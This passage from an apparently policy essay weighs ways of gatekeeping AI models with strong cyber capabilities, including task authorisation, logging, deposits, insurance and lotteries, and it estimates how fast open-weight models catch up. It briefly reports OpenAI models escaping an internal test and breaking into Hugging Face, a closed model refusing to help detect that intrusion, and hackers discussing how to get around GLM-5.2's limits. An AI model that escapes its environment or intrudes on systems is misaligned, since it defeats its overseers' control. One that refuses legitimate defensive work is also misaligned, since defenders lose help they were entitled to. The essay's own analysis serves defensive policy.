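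But most of Anthropic's list consists of acts, and banning an act does not settle who should have the capability behind it. A tester with Red Team Access can write an exploit that would also work for extortion, so even if Anthropic forbids extortion to everyone, it still has to decide whom to trust with the exploit. The ban on stated malicious intent stops only people who state it. Some of the prohibited acts also have legitimate versions, such as a shop flooding its own website with traffic before a sale to test whether it can handle the load.

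Refusing all users can replace vetting only where the capability has little protective use. The developer's own staff would still have access, as would any government that can demand it. Howard's worry about concentrated power is most serious here, because the group with access is as small as it can be.

### Licensing the task and monitoring use

A gatekeeper could instead verify a user's identity, authorize a particular task and record what happens. People would then be held responsible for what they did, rather than judged by checks that are bad at predicting character. Nobody can prove that they will never commit a crime, but a security tester whose activity looks suspicious can show the client's written permission.

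Anthropic already uses some alternatives to testing the user. An approved firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to outside customers, and a company officer must sign off on each one. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed. A rural clinic can therefore benefit from a restricted model without passing any test. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output.

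The gatekeeper could ask for proof of authorisation before letting anyone use the model to test live systems. The system's owner would sign a permission listing the computers and dates it covers, and place an agreed code on the system to show that they control it. The gatekeeper would then let the model connect only to those computers. The BlackCat conspirators had good professional credentials, but their victims would never have signed a permission for the attacks.

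This protects much less against the misuse of a model that finds unknown flaws, because anyone can download a popular browser and examine it on their own computer without permission. For such a model, the gatekeeper could require users, as a condition of access, to report every flaw to the software's maker within a few days, and check the logs to see whether they did. It would learn that a user had broken this rule only afterwards, perhaps too late to stop the first attack.

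Sellers of synthetic DNA have screened both customers and orders under voluntary US guidance published in 2010. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls that the experts were better at identifying dangerous sequences than at understanding customers' intentions. This supports paying more attention to the task than to the person. Checking the task is easier for DNA, though, because a seller can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, while nobody can list the software flaws that a model has yet to find.

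Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's approval does not make a business ready to use a powerful cyber model. A hospital, for example, might prevent accidents without testing users by requiring a second engineer to approve each command before the model runs it on a machine that patients depend on.

Deposits could give users a financial reason to behave well. Suppose a misuser would gain G and has a probability q of getting caught and losing a deposit D. If money is all that matters to them and they keep the gain, misuse stops paying when:

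D > G / q

The BlackCat conspirators' share of one ransom was about $960,000. If they had an even chance of getting caught, a deposit would have to exceed $1.92 million to deter them. A firm that borrowed that sum at 8% would pay about $154,000 a year in interest. A deposit large enough to deter crime would in effect be a test of wealth, since a bank could afford the interest but a freelancer could not.

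Insurance spreads the cost and is better suited to accidents. If a testing firm has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing $5 million of damage, the average cost is $10,000 a year, and the premium would be somewhat higher. Insurers might reward careful firms with a discount. But they generally don't cover their customers' own crimes, and no policy could cover a pandemic. An insurer would also want to know whom it was insuring, so it might reintroduce the background checks that the gatekeeper had given up.

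The main drawback of controlling use is the loss of privacy. Logs of security work can contain clients' secrets and details of unrepaired flaws, so anyone who stole them would learn where to attack. Logs can also expose legitimate users, such as a journalist investigating a government's use of spyware, to that government. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. This reduces the danger of one large store, but a dishonest customer might delete the evidence. The gatekeeper could keep a short digital fingerprint of each log, which would reveal any change to the log but not its contents.

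Determined people can evade identity verification, and a log with a false name is of limited use. The gatekeeper can still use it to identify which account to close and which systems' operators to warn.

### Lotteries and quotas

Choosing among applicants at random may be fairest. One model is López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery, which would randomly select and prepare new voters for each election. *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (2021) argues that the lottery would insult nobody, because it treats everyone as unprepared at first but able to learn.

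López-Guerra imagines a society that picks some citizens at random to live as billionaires for a day. They would hardly come to see themselves as superior, since they owe their position to luck and lose it the next morning. The same should hold for voters picked by lottery, who might not be picked next time.

Critics doubt that this provides enough equality. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* argues that the lottery conflicts with self-government in which everyone participates fully. López-Guerra's own first paper on the idea, *The enfranchisement lottery* (2011), concluded that universal suffrage was better on balance because people are more likely to see its elections as fair.

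A gatekeeper could set a low threshold, such as a confirmed identity and a short safety course, and draw lots among the people who meet it. Losing the draw would not be a judgment of a person's honesty or skill. But failing the threshold would be more insulting than failing a hard exam, because almost everyone else passes. The comparison with billionaires for a day also requires the places to rotate. If the winners kept access for ten years, they could build a lasting advantage, and the losers would take little comfort from knowing it was won by luck. Monthly rotation would force testers to stop halfway through their work. A term of about a year, with time to finish current projects, seems a reasonable compromise.

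Choosing users by lottery does not make up for the loss of the tool to those who are not chosen. A hospital engineer who loses the lottery is no better able to protect the hospital than one whom a reviewer refused.

López-Guerra's reply to people who prefer competence tests doesn't apply to dangerous AI capabilities either. He accepts that some participants would learn little from the preparation, but says only the electorate's collective choice matters. A few badly informed voters are harmless if the rest outvote them, but one careless tester can crash a hospital's computers whatever the other 999 do.

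A lottery improves safety only if there is a good reason to limit the number of users. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, about 95,000 passed the character check, including one attacker. If the gatekeeper gave 1,000 of them access at random, the attacker would have about a 1% chance of getting in, but the number of defenders would fall in the same proportion. The limit makes sense if 1,000 testers would find most of the flaws the model can find, because the other 94,000 would then add little protection and almost all the risk. But if thousands of different systems each need somebody to look after them, 1,000 users would be too few. A gatekeeper could partly solve this by holding separate draws for people who protect hospitals, water utilities and volunteer-run software.

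Research funders face a similar problem when they have more good proposals than money and can't reliably rank them. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which has chosen some of its grants by lot. A lottery could also let AI gatekeepers measure the effects of access, which they can't do when they choose applicants on merit. Winners and losers of a draw differ only by chance, so gatekeepers could compare how many flaws each group repairs and how many accidents each causes.

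### How long a restriction lasts

All these arrangements, except open access, work only while the capability is hard to get elsewhere. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well on a cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The research group Epoch AI runs the index.

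Other tests had similar results. In July, AISI reported that the previous version, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months before it. The lag was four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

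Results on a single test can make the lag seem to disappear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The lag also varies over time, growing until the next strong open-weight model arrives and then dropping. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If GLM-5.3 matched it, as Lambert believes, and Z.ai published the files in late August as planned, the head start for that capability lasted less than five months.

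Some honest users have already turned to open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perrigo reports that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to help. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier.

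Criminals are interested for similar reasons. Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. It is also cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models it resembled.

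A company can still keep its newest model from most people for several months. Tom Uren therefore goes too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) when he reads a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer limit offensive AI to benign users. But once an open-weight model can do the same work, refusing a harmless applicant protects hardly anyone and pushes that person towards a model with no log for investigators to read.

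### What six months are worth

Defenders can fix many vulnerabilities if they get access to a model before attackers do. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting early access to Mythos Preview. That was about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months combined. Before that, Anthropic had used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

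The value of a delay depends on such repairs. Suppose attackers with a new model would do $10 million of damage a month if nobody repaired anything, and defenders with the same model can steadily remove 80% of the danger over six months. The remaining 20% comes from machines that nobody updates. The table gives the total damage over two years.

| What happens | Damage over two years | Saved by the delay |
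|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once, and defenders start repairs | $72 million | None |
| Six-month delay, with repairs at full speed | $36 million | $36 million |
| Six-month delay, with repairs at half speed until everyone has the model | $42 million | $30 million |
| Six-month delay, with no repairs until everyone has the model | $60 million | $12 million |

In the second row, attackers arrive after defenders have fixed most of the flaws, and the delay halves the damage. In the last row, defenders have fixed nothing, so the delay only postpones the same attacks by six months, and the $12 million is damage that now falls after the two years end. The figures are invented, but they show why it matters so much how many defenders a gatekeeper admits. If a strict test turned away enough of them to halve the speed of repairs, it would cost $6 million in this example. To be worthwhile,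 it would have to prevent at least that much damage from misuse by the people it kept out.

A repair also helps only when it reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore increase the danger for a few days or weeks. jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI has made flaws quick to find and fix, and that getting the fixes onto people's machines is now the hard part. The clinic with a fifteen-year-old appointment system may gain nothing from the six months unless someone replaces that system.

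In biology, a delay can be much closer to the last row of the table. Six months might be enough to build up stocks of protective equipment or start work on a vaccine, but not to protect most people against a pathogen that nobody has seen yet. The cybersecurity estimates also don't show how long the delay in biology would be, since AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities.
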